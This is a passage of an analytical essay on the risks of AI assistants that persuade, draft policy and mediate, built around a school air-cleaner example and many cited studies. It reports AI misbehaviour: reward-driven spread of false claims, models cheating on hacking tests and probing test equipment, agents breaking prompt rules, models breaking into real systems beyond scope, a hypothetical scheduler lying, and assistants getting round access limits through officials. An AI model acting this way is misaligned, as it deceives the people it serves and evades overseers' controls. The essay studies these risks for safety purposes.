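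The effect is common but not universal, since disinformation fell in the last case, and it is usually small in absolute terms after a single round of training. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain didn't depend entirely on simulated customers. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The invented detail made the pitch more specific, and nothing in the training penalised it.

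An agency could easily make the same mistake with adoption rates. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's letters overstate the life of the filter, that these letters win over 60% of boards, and that honest letters win over 50%. If developers train the assistant only on successful letters, the share with the false claim rises to 2.4%, because

0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.024.

If each new batch has the same mix of false and honest letters as the last batch's winners, the ratio of false letters to honest ones grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. False letters make up about 11% of the batch after ten rounds and 44% after twenty. This happens even though nobody at the agency has asked for a false letter, and it doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive.

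Engineers could stop this growth by comparing successful letters with their signed record and discarding the false ones before each round of training. They would need to catch only slightly more than one false letter in six, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. But this assumes they are equally likely to catch any false letter. An error they never catch would keep spreading at the full rate, and so would a letter that is accurate in every sentence but omits the chance of early failure. The agency could avoid much of this if it didn't reward adoption at all, and instead rewarded the assistant when board members who have read a letter can correctly describe the design's drawbacks.

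### What assistants will agree to argue

Developers train their assistants to refuse some kinds of persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (FAR.AI, February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether recent models would argue for harmful things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any trick to get round its safeguards. All three companies have released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

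Refusals of this kind do little to protect a school board. In the petition experiments, models from all three companies followed an instruction to seek signatures for respectable causes, such as protecting trees, without revealing that they were trying to persuade anyone. An air cleaner for children is just as respectable a cause, and an assistant has no obvious reason to refuse to write a one-sided letter about it.

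Models that refuse extreme requests can also be useful to people who hide what they are doing. Hackenburg and colleagues mention in their study of expert persuaders that covert influence campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. OpenAI has reported banning ChatGPT accounts behind several covert campaigns, many of which attracted little engagement. Getting material in front of people can be harder than writing it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many platforms check who their users are, and that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each viewer.

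### The case for scepticism

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, doubts that even a superhuman AI would be very persuasive. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds. On this view, even an AI that argues very well would have to overcome listeners' existing beliefs and their suspicion of whoever is behind it.

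The best support for scepticism is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

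Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would change the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

This is partly because the hidden argument seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But lack of exposure explains only some of the gap. Among people whose chatbot did argue the point because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a proper discussion. Users also rated the service as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

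Mercier's view fits these results well, and it also fits the steep fading over several months and the lack of extra vaccinations in Sehgal's trial. It fits the open conversations less well, because an average shift of 13.9 points after 15 minutes is large for political persuasion. Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment on giving, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Sceptics seem right that AI can't easily change a population's beliefs over the long term, but their case is weaker for a single decision made soon after a conversation.

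School boards face decisions of the second kind. A board can't ignore a funding proposal the way a chatbot user ignores basic income, because considering proposals is its job. The agency would therefore get the long, focused exchange that Velez and colleagues found so rare in ordinary use. But unlike survey participants, who have nothing at stake, board members spend real money, argue with one another in meetings and hear from parents who object. No experiment has measured how much an AI can sway a school board, and the figures from paid surveys are probably too high.

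### Honest persuasion and manipulation

The evidence mixes two hazards, manipulation and honest persuasion, which call for different safeguards. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement, for instance through false claims or a concealed purpose. Honest persuasion uses true claims, states the drawbacks and makes clear who is asking for what. Even an assistant that persuades honestly could do harm because it reaches so many people.

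Hiding the purpose doesn't seem to help the persuader much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when the AI simply listed sponsored items first. When the AI actively promoted them, 55.5% chose one despite clear labels and a warning, only slightly fewer than without the labels. When the AI was told to conceal its intent, 40.7% did. Together with the basic income experiment, these results suggest that subtlety weakens persuasion by making the argument less direct. They also suggest that a notice at the top of a letter, telling the board that an AI wrote it to promote air cleaners, would be fair to the board but wouldn't protect it much.

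Rules against manipulation can at least refer to things people can check. Engineers can compare the assistant's claims with their record, and the agency can require the assistant to state its purpose. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in the answers. These checks partly answer Garrabrant's worry that overseers can't distinguish honest from manipulative thinking, since overseers can judge some of the results without reading the thoughts. The checks don't help with omissions that nobody thinks to look for.

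Honest persuasion creates a different problem when one assistant does all of it. Suppose a human official has a 5% chance of overlooking a serious weakness in the case for the air cleaner. If 100 officials each advise one board independently, about five boards will get bad advice, but somebody will almost certainly notice the weakness and can warn the others. If a single assistant with the same 5% chance advises all 100 boards, the average number of badly advised boards is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every board makes the same mistake.

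Scale also affects what boards pay attention to. A board with a leaking roof may receive an accurate, well-argued case for air cleaners, with patient and prompt answers to every question, and nothing comparable from the roofer. Even if every statement in that case is true, the board could still buy air cleaners when it should have fixed the roof first. Hackenburg and colleagues think the outcome could be better if cheap persuasion also helps small charities and local groups compete with richer rivals. That would require others competing for the board's money to have assistants too, and board members to have time to read what they all send.

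Fact-checking addresses neither problem. The agency would need to limit how much the assistant sends, and it could pay someone outside the project to write each board a short page on the best reasons not to buy.

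## Policy drafting and coordination by AI assistants

An AI assistant that helps draft or coordinate policy can affect the outcome through what it suggests, leaves out or puts first, without openly arguing with anyone. An official who asks it for a first draft of a building code, or manufacturers and school boards who ask it for wording they can all accept, have less reason to be on guard than a school board member reading a letter in favour of air cleaners. The board member knows that the letter's writer wants something, whereas the assistant seems to be doing a chore.

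### Writing with a biased assistant

Research on this began when Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote unaided. The others, split into two groups, used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept the suggestions word by word. The researchers gave the editor's model, OpenAI's GPT-3, hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad.

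Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and a smaller effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the text. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. On average, each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

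These participants might just have learned new arguments, and nobody had recorded their opinions beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues dealt with both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some saw suggestions in favour of the tests as they typed, while others read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. The suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, a stronger effect than the list had. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

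For the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards the position it favoured, while the control group's didn't change. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three quarters of participants considered the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

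The experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers can't yet say why the shift happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often started to judge the assistant's suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

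An AI assistant may affect a building code more by raising topics than by changing officials' opinions. An official can disagree with everything the assistant says about air cleaners and still write a code about the subjects it raised.

All these assistants had instructions to take a side. An agency's assistant might have such instructions too, although nobody would call them bias. For example, an agency that wants the air cleaner adopted could reasonably ask its assistant to "draft a code that gives schools credit for cleaning their indoor air," and this request would steer the assistant toward favoring adoption.

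Assistants also change what people seem to think without being instructed to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, which the writer could edit to reflect their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, usually very lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

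Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. The gap in confidence was largest for writers who had sounded unsure, falling from 18.3 points near the bottom of the range to 2.6 near the top. Warnings didn't make writers edit more, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reduce the exaggeration. Training a separate model to pick more faithful versions helped, but writers liked those versions less.

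In the school project, this could damage the consultation on a draft code. Suppose half the caretakers who respond are unsure whether they can change the filters safely. If they all polish their comments with an assistant, the agency may receive confident letters and never learn about these doubts.

### Governments that draft with AI

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would oversee the work. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* reports that the government expected to issue legislation up to 70% faster. Most early reactions expressed more alarm about the plan than this essay does.

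In January 2026 the system was still in development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, promised full human oversight and said that AI could inform decisions but authority must stay with people (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* summarises the government's white paper, under which AI would draft legislation within limits that people set and an authorised person would stay in command at every critical point. The system would also track each law's effects against chosen measures, and lawmakers could use the results to adjust the law. Lawmakers would learn sooner when a law isn't working, but the tracking would also favour laws that score well on the chosen measures. These are plans, so they don't show how carefully anyone will read the drafts.

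More is known about the US Department of Transportation's plans because staff talked to reporters. In early 2026, ProPublica reported that a presenter at a demonstration told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

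People would review these drafts at least twice, in the department and then at the White House. But one employee understood the presenter to mean that the staff's job would be to proofread the machine's output. The document Gemini produced at the demonstration also seemed to lack the text of the regulation that would go into the federal code, which even careful proofreading would not have supplied.

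Other American agencies use AI for smaller parts of the job. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, and that former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

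The threat of losing in court could make agencies review drafts more carefully, but only if opponents can find out which drafts to challenge. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that readers often can't detect it (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). This secrecy also makes it very hard for outsiders to study how well human review works, because they can't compare the error rates of AI-drafted and human-drafted rules without knowing which are which.

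### What a signature can check

Suppose the assistant drafts a 30-page code for classroom air cleaners, covering particle removal, noise and filter changes. An experienced official reads it line by line, corrects two errors and signs. The code doesn't mention that the wiring in old school buildings can't support a unit in every room. The official knows about old wiring and would probably have thought of it when writing the code from scratch, but nothing in the draft brought it to mind.

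Safety engineers face the same problem when they review a list of hazards that an AI wrote. In a theoretical paper, Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes four ways in which the list can narrow their search:

- The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of.
- Reviewers spend most of their time checking what is on the list.
- They doubt themselves when they find something the AI missed.
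- Managers see how fast the AI works and allow less time.

Siddique multiplies these effects together. Let *a* be the share of hazards that the AI finds and *h* the share that a person would find alone with enough time. If the AI goes first, the expected share that the two find is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h*,

where *s* is the part of the person's ability that survives reading the AI's list and *t* is the part of the usual time that the person gets. Siddique sets *s* at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, one factor for each of the first three effects. With *a* = 0.65, *h* = 0.85 and *t* = 0.6, the result is 0.68. The person would have found 85% of the hazards alone, so adding the AI has made the analysis worse.

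Siddique acknowledges measuring none of these values, which are plausible guesses based on research into how people use automation. Siddique also mistakenly states that letting the AI go first does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards. The formula gives about 84%, so the AI would have to be almost as good as the person it assists.

Alternatively, the person could write a list of hazards first and then ask the AI what is missing. Siddique estimates that this would find 90% of hazards, assuming the person has the full amount of time. The table instead cuts the time by the same 40% for each arrangement.

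| Who goes first | Hazards found with full time | With 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 85% | 51% |
| The AI, then a person reviews | 70% | 68% |
| A person, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

Having a person go first has a large advantage over having the AI go first only if the person has time to think. Once managers cut that time, having the AI go first looks just as good as having a person go first, and much better than having a person work alone. Managers may then credit the AI with solving a problem they created. A 30-day target at the Department of Transportation would put this kind of pressure on staff.

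A better AI would change the ranking. If the AI found 95% of hazards instead of 65%, letting it go first would catch nearly 96% with full time, while starting with a person would catch 92%, because people in Siddique's model reject some of the AI's good suggestions. An agency that cared only about the number of hazards found would then let the AI go first. But the reviewer would add less than one percentage point, so their signature would no longer be much of an independent audit. It would offer little protection if the AI's few omissions were serious or all favoured the same party.

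Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Forming an opinion first therefore gives only partial protection against an AI's bias, at least for quick judgements like these. An official with 20 years' experience of school buildings might change their answer less often.

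A human reviewer who has time and knows the subject can reasonably check what a draft contains, but will often miss what it omits. The agency could catch more omissions by asking a building inspector, a fire officer and a caretaker to separately list what the code has to cover before they see a draft. The assistant would turn their lists into clauses, and an official would check that the clauses covered every item. Naaman told Science News that he similarly writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. The agency's process would use up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and it would still miss anything that none of the three people thought of.

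### Agreeing on a standard

In deployment work, an assistant's understanding of people may be most useful for coordination. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their views on a political question. One model wrote several candidate statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as in an election, and showed the group the winning statements. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the AI revised it.

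Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that AI would outperform a professional mediator. The AI also didn't check facts.

The model that predicts rankings closely resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, a predictor of whether people would approve of something. The method works because of this model, so an agency couldn't remove it and keep the benefit.

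A mediator of this kind could help break the deadlock over air cleaners. Manufacturers might invest if the test standard stayed fixed for five years, the standards body might start work if two manufacturers committed, and school boards might buy if the building code gave them credit. None wants to be the first to commit publicly. If each tells the mediator privately what it would do and on what conditions, the mediator can see that the conditions are compatible and propose a deal that all sign on the same day.

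An AI mediator could also steer the parties without lying. Suppose everyone would accept a minimum filter life anywhere between 1,000 and 3,000 hours, and a filter costs $60. If manufacturers build to the minimum, a classroom that runs its air cleaner for 1,100 hours a year spends $66 a year on filters with a 1,000-hour minimum and $22 with a 3,000-hour minimum. Over 10,000 classrooms, the mediator's choice could shift up to $440,000 a year between schools and manufacturers. Neither side would know how much further the other would have gone.

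The order of discussion can matter even more. Suppose the parties disagree about when to test the units, and their preferences are as follows.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Laboratory test | Test at installation | Yearly test |
| School boards | Test at installation | Yearly test | Laboratory test |
| Health officials | Yearly test | Laboratory test | Test at installation |

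Two of the three prefer a laboratory test to one at installation, two prefer a test at installation to a yearly one, and two prefer a yearly test to a laboratory one. If the mediator first has them choose between the laboratory and installation tests, the laboratory test wins, then loses to the yearly test. If it starts with the installation and yearly tests, the installation test wins, then loses to the laboratory test. Whichever option comes up last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the standard. This is an old result in voting theory, and it applies equally to a human chair. Combining full rankings, as Tessler's system does, avoids this problem, but in this case it produces a three-way tie, so it still needs a tie-breaking rule.

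Another risk is that a system that looks for statements people will endorse may settle on a vague phrase, such as "maintained in good working order", that the manufacturers and the health officials interpret differently. They would all approve it, then argue about its meaning a year later when an inspector has to apply it.

In later writing experiments, Röttger and colleagues found that readers saw AI-assisted writers as more alike than the same people when they wrote without AI, on 22 of 29 measures. If parties use assistants to state their positions, a mediator may find common ground partly because the assistants have obscured real differences, and the resulting agreement may not last.

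The agency can reduce these risks by having the mediator publish every version that came close to winning, including the range of numbers the parties would have accepted. The parties would then see what they had given up. But they may be less frank with a mediator that will publish their limits, and their frankness in private made the deal possible. As a compromise, the mediator could publish the versions and show the limits only to an outside auditor. The parties could also draw lots for the order of votes, which has no downside.

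Human mediators are biased too, but the same assistant could mediate in every state, so a bias too small to notice in one negotiation could shape a whole country's standards.

### When people stop doing the work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower hazard than a poor draft or an agreement that favors one side. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers, so those people can influence these institutions by bargaining, refusing or leaving. As AI takes over the work, institutions depend on people less, and people lose this influence even if they keep the right to vote and no AI seeks power or means harm. The process can reinforce itself, because companies that need fewer workers can press governments for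 rules that suit such companies.

Writing a building code without AI involves dozens of people. An inspector can say that a clause is impossible to apply, and a lawyer can refuse to approve it. Someone who thinks the code favors one manufacturer can tell a journalist. These people slow the work down, sometimes for bad reasons, but each of them can also stop the project. If an assistant does their work, the head of the agency needs only the assistant and one person to sign.

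Some people in government appear to think this way. ProPublica reported that Justin Ubert, a US transport official, predicted at a conference in January 2026 that people would eventually be left to oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". His department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. These losses were due to staff cuts, not AI, but they left fewer people who could tell whether an AI-written rule was any good.

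People keep the legal authority to take drafting back from AI assistants, but doing so gets harder as they lose the skill. A country that has used an assistant for building codes for two years still has plenty of people who can write them. After 20 years, most of those people will have retired, and their successors will have learned to edit the assistant's drafts instead of writing codes themselves. Taking the work back would then mean years of worse codes, which few ministers would choose.

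Assistants can also give influence to people who have very little of it. Few parents can read a 300-page building code, but with an assistant they could find the clause that affects their child's classroom and write a useful objection. Nick Caputo, an AI governance researcher at Johns Hopkins University, takes an optimistic view of AI in the civil service. The economist James Broughel replied in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that unless somebody holds agencies accountable for results, they may use AI to produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions, which he calls "scrutability theater". Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives. Their exchange suggests that the effect of AI depends heavily on who can punish an agency for a bad rule, which a legislature can change.

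Sceptics can also question how much influence the public had before AI. People outside government have never known exactly who writes regulations. Dooling points out that contractors write some of them and that outside interests may supply the wording. If lobbyists already draft the clause on air filters, the public may not lose any influence when an assistant replaces them. Dooling doesn't draw that conclusion, and thinks AI removes what was left of the assumption that agencies control their own rules.

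Finally, if assistants do what people want, people could ask them to watch for a loss of influence and help prevent it. This seems to be the best reply, and it may well work within a single agency, but it works less well between competitors. An agency or company that keeps people in the process will be slower than one that doesn't, and each one's assistant may correctly advise it to keep up. Preventing the loss would take an agreement among all of them, such as a law requiring a minimum number of human drafters.

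Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't measure how fast it operates, so we can't conclude from their argument that any particular use of an assistant is dangerous. Using one for a single air-cleaner project would make almost no difference. The adoption role matters because science-only AI is meant to produce a great many discoveries, each of which needs rules and agreements. An assistant that handled all of them would be doing a large part of a government's work.

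Reviewers of the science-only AI would miss this hazard. They could test every design and search the AI for any trace of thinking about people, and they would get the same results whether 50 officials or one assistant had written the building code. Checking the assistant's drafts one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every draft could be accurate and fair, and the change in the agency would take years to show.

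The agency could record how often officials change the substance of a draft and how often anyone stops a project. It could also have staff write one code in ten without the assistant. If those codes started to take much longer, or inspectors complained about them more often, the agency would know that it was losing the ability to judge the codes written with the assistant.

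## Whether a narrow role limits a general assistant

Premise 3 of the objection is plainly true. An agency that gives deployment work to a human-facing assistant brings back a capable model of humans. Defenders of the adoption role can reply that such a model is dangerous only when an AI has some way to use it, and that an assistant that drafts letters and answers questions has very few ways to do so.

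### The defence

Most of the job takes only ordinary social skill, so the agency doesn't need an assistant that can out-argue world-class debaters. A school board wants to know how loud the air cleaner is, who changes the filter and what happens if next year's budget is smaller. A competent clerk with the engineers' record and a telephone could answer all of these questions.

The assistant also produces text that officials can read and keep. A science-only AI might design a catalyst that no chemist understands, but a school board has to be able to understand a letter written to it. Anyone with the record can find false claims in the letter by comparing the two.

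Slow institutions limit how quickly the assistant's work takes effect. Suppose 1,000 school boards consider the air cleaner over a year, about 19 a week. The assistant could write to all of them in an afternoon, but they would still vote at their usual meetings. If an engineer finds a mistake in the letters after four weeks, about 77 boards will have voted, and the agency can warn the other 923 or so.

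The agency can also withhold authority. An assistant limited to drafting and answering can't sign a contract, spend money or change a building code. Many of its errors are reversible too, since a school can switch off a bad air cleaner and the agency can send a correction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible threats from the company's models separately from irreversible ones.

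On this view, the worst likely result of a bad assistant is that a few hundred schools get air cleaners that work less well than hoped. That harm is real, but much smaller than what Kumar and Garrabrant feared from one AI with both great scientific ability and a detailed model of people.

Withholding authority is the strongest of these points, because the agency controls it directly. Readable text helps officials catch false claims but does much less to reveal omissions. Institutions may give up their slow pace. The US Department of Transportation, for example, wanted AI drafting so that it could write rules in 30 days. Decisions also become harder to reverse over time. A board can't easily recover money it has spent, and after five years under a building code, manufacturers will have built factories to suit it.

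### Physics or marketing

Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, he went further and agreed, without much confidence, that people perhaps shouldn't build AI systems for tasks so close to manipulation. Shah was more optimistic than Garrabrant about overseeing AI, so his caution counts against the hope that good oversight will make the adoption role safe.

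Some deployment tasks are close to engineering and others are marketing. One way to sort them is to ask whether the right answer depends on who is reading. The most effective opening paragraph depends on the school board, but the air cleaner's noise level in decibels doesn't. By this test, turning a parts list into a purchasing form and checking whether a classroom's wiring can supply the unit are close to engineering, while deciding which objection to answer first is marketing. Policy drafting falls in between, because a clause has to be technically correct and also hold up against a contractor who wants to get round it.

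The agency could give the assistant only the tasks close to engineering and leave the rest to officials. But it would lose much of the time it hoped to save, since persuading and negotiating take longer than filling in forms. The assistant would also still be able to do the marketing. Shah's advice is about which tasks people develop AI for, and the developers of a general assistant have already trained it for nearly all of them.

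### The job and the model

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an assistant by what its designers intend it to do, not by what it can do. Similarly, a human sales assistant is someone who is supposed to recommend products, whether or not they are good at it. This definition makes it possible to say that an assistant has malfunctioned, but it also means that a job title is very little guide to ability. Even an assistant with a narrow job, they note, may use general capabilities to do it.

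An assistant deployed to answer questions about air filters still runs on a model that can do much more. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate a huge range of characters during their initial training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. In one of the paper's examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To produce this, the model has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know, and it keeps that ability when its job is to discuss filters.

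Gabriel and colleagues recount a thought experiment by Shah and others about an assistant with a very narrow job, scheduling its user's meetings. During training the user liked to meet in restaurants, so the assistant learned to pursue restaurant meetings as a goal. Then a pandemic begins, and the user would rather stay at home. The assistant lies about how well a vaccine works, and the user goes to the restaurant and falls ill. Nobody has reported a scheduler doing this, but the example shows why a short list of duties isn't enough to limit an assistant. This one was still only arranging meetings, but it used an ability to deceive that the job didn't require.

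An agency that wanted a truly narrow assistant would have to change the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes separate modules that developers can switch off. Switching them off might remove an assistant's knowledge of viruses or explosives, which it doesn't need to write a letter about air cleaners. It is much harder to see how developers could remove the knowledge of people that allows manipulation while keeping the knowledge that makes a letter clear. Using a smaller model isn't reliable either, because tuning can make even a small one very persuasive.

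### Instructions, training and access

If the model stays general, the agency has to limit what it does. Instructions prohibit certain actions, training makes the assistant less inclined to take them, and access limits remove the means to take them, such as an email account.

Instructions are the easiest way to limit an assistant to a narrow role, but also the weakest. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text. Many models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. When the prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, the prompt increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to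 probing the test equipment.

Instructions also fail in more ordinary work. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) studied AI agents with specific jobs, such as airline customer service. When the agents' rules were only in the prompt, they broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. One airline agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, although its instructions prohibited this. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a better model, cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20% on one set of tasks, but 20% would still be far too high for an agency that sends 1,000 letters.

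Hong and colleagues then enforced the rules with ordinary software that blocks a forbidden action before it happens. They judged that software could enforce 74% of the rules they analysed, nearly always with a simple check. The agents completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because they tried something else when an action was blocked.

These limits hold even if the model behaves badly, which makes them the most valuable kind for the adoption role. But they are poorly suited to the role's main hazard. Software can block a letter to an unapproved address and check that the engineers' record is attached, but it can't check whether the letter is fair. The rules that matter most to a school board probably require judgement.

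| Kind of limit | Example in the school project | If the assistant behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt forbids the assistant to exaggerate | It can ignore the prompt |
| Training | Developers reward it for stating drawbacks | The training has already failed |
| Access | It has no email account and no internet connection | The limit holds unless someone sets it up wrongly or acts on the assistant's behalf |

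People sometimes set up access wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

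The developers' usual safeguards against hacking were off in all these tests, and writing to school boards gives an assistant far less reason to hack anything. The incidents are still a warning against relying on an untested limit, because everyone involved in the first four cases believed the limit was in place.

An assistant that understands people can also get around limits on its access through the officials it works with, who have the access it lacks. If it can't send an email, it can write a draft that an official will find easy to approve. If it can't see the science-only AI's files, it can tell the official that one more table from them would make the letter clearer. These actions can be innocent, and a good human assistant would do the same. But they mean that limiting access restricts an AI with a very good model of people less than an AI without one.

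### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers test their assistants in a limited range of situations, and an agency will use an assistant in a situation they didn't test. The value of training therefore depends on how well good behaviour carries over to new situations.

Bad behaviour learned in a narrow task can spread to unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code, in reply to simple programming requests, led it to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this effect, called emergent misalignment, by noting that a malicious character might slip security flaws into someone else's program, so the training makes the model's assistant more like a malicious character in general. When the training requests openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the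 broad effect disappears.

Suppose an agency adapts an assistant to its own work by training it on past letters, some of which overstate the life of a filter. The assistant may repeat the false claim in new letters. Through emergent misalignment, it could also become less honest about subjects the letters never mentioned. Nobody has tested this with letters to school boards, and a few exaggerations are much milder than thousands of examples of sabotaged code. The possibility is still a reason to be careful when training an assistant on the records of a narrow job.

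Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained two OpenAI models identically for 95% of the computing power. For the remaining 5%, one model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution in conversations about health. It improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. When this training covered many subjects, the trained model beat its comparison model on 44 of 53 tests and did significantly worse on three. Its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53.

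The same researchers found only a weak relationship between tests of good behaviour. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two tests was about 0.1, where 1 would mean both tests always ranked the models in the same order. A model that does well at admitting mistakes may therefore do badly at resisting flattery. The agency can't infer from a good score on one test that the assistant will be fair to school boards.

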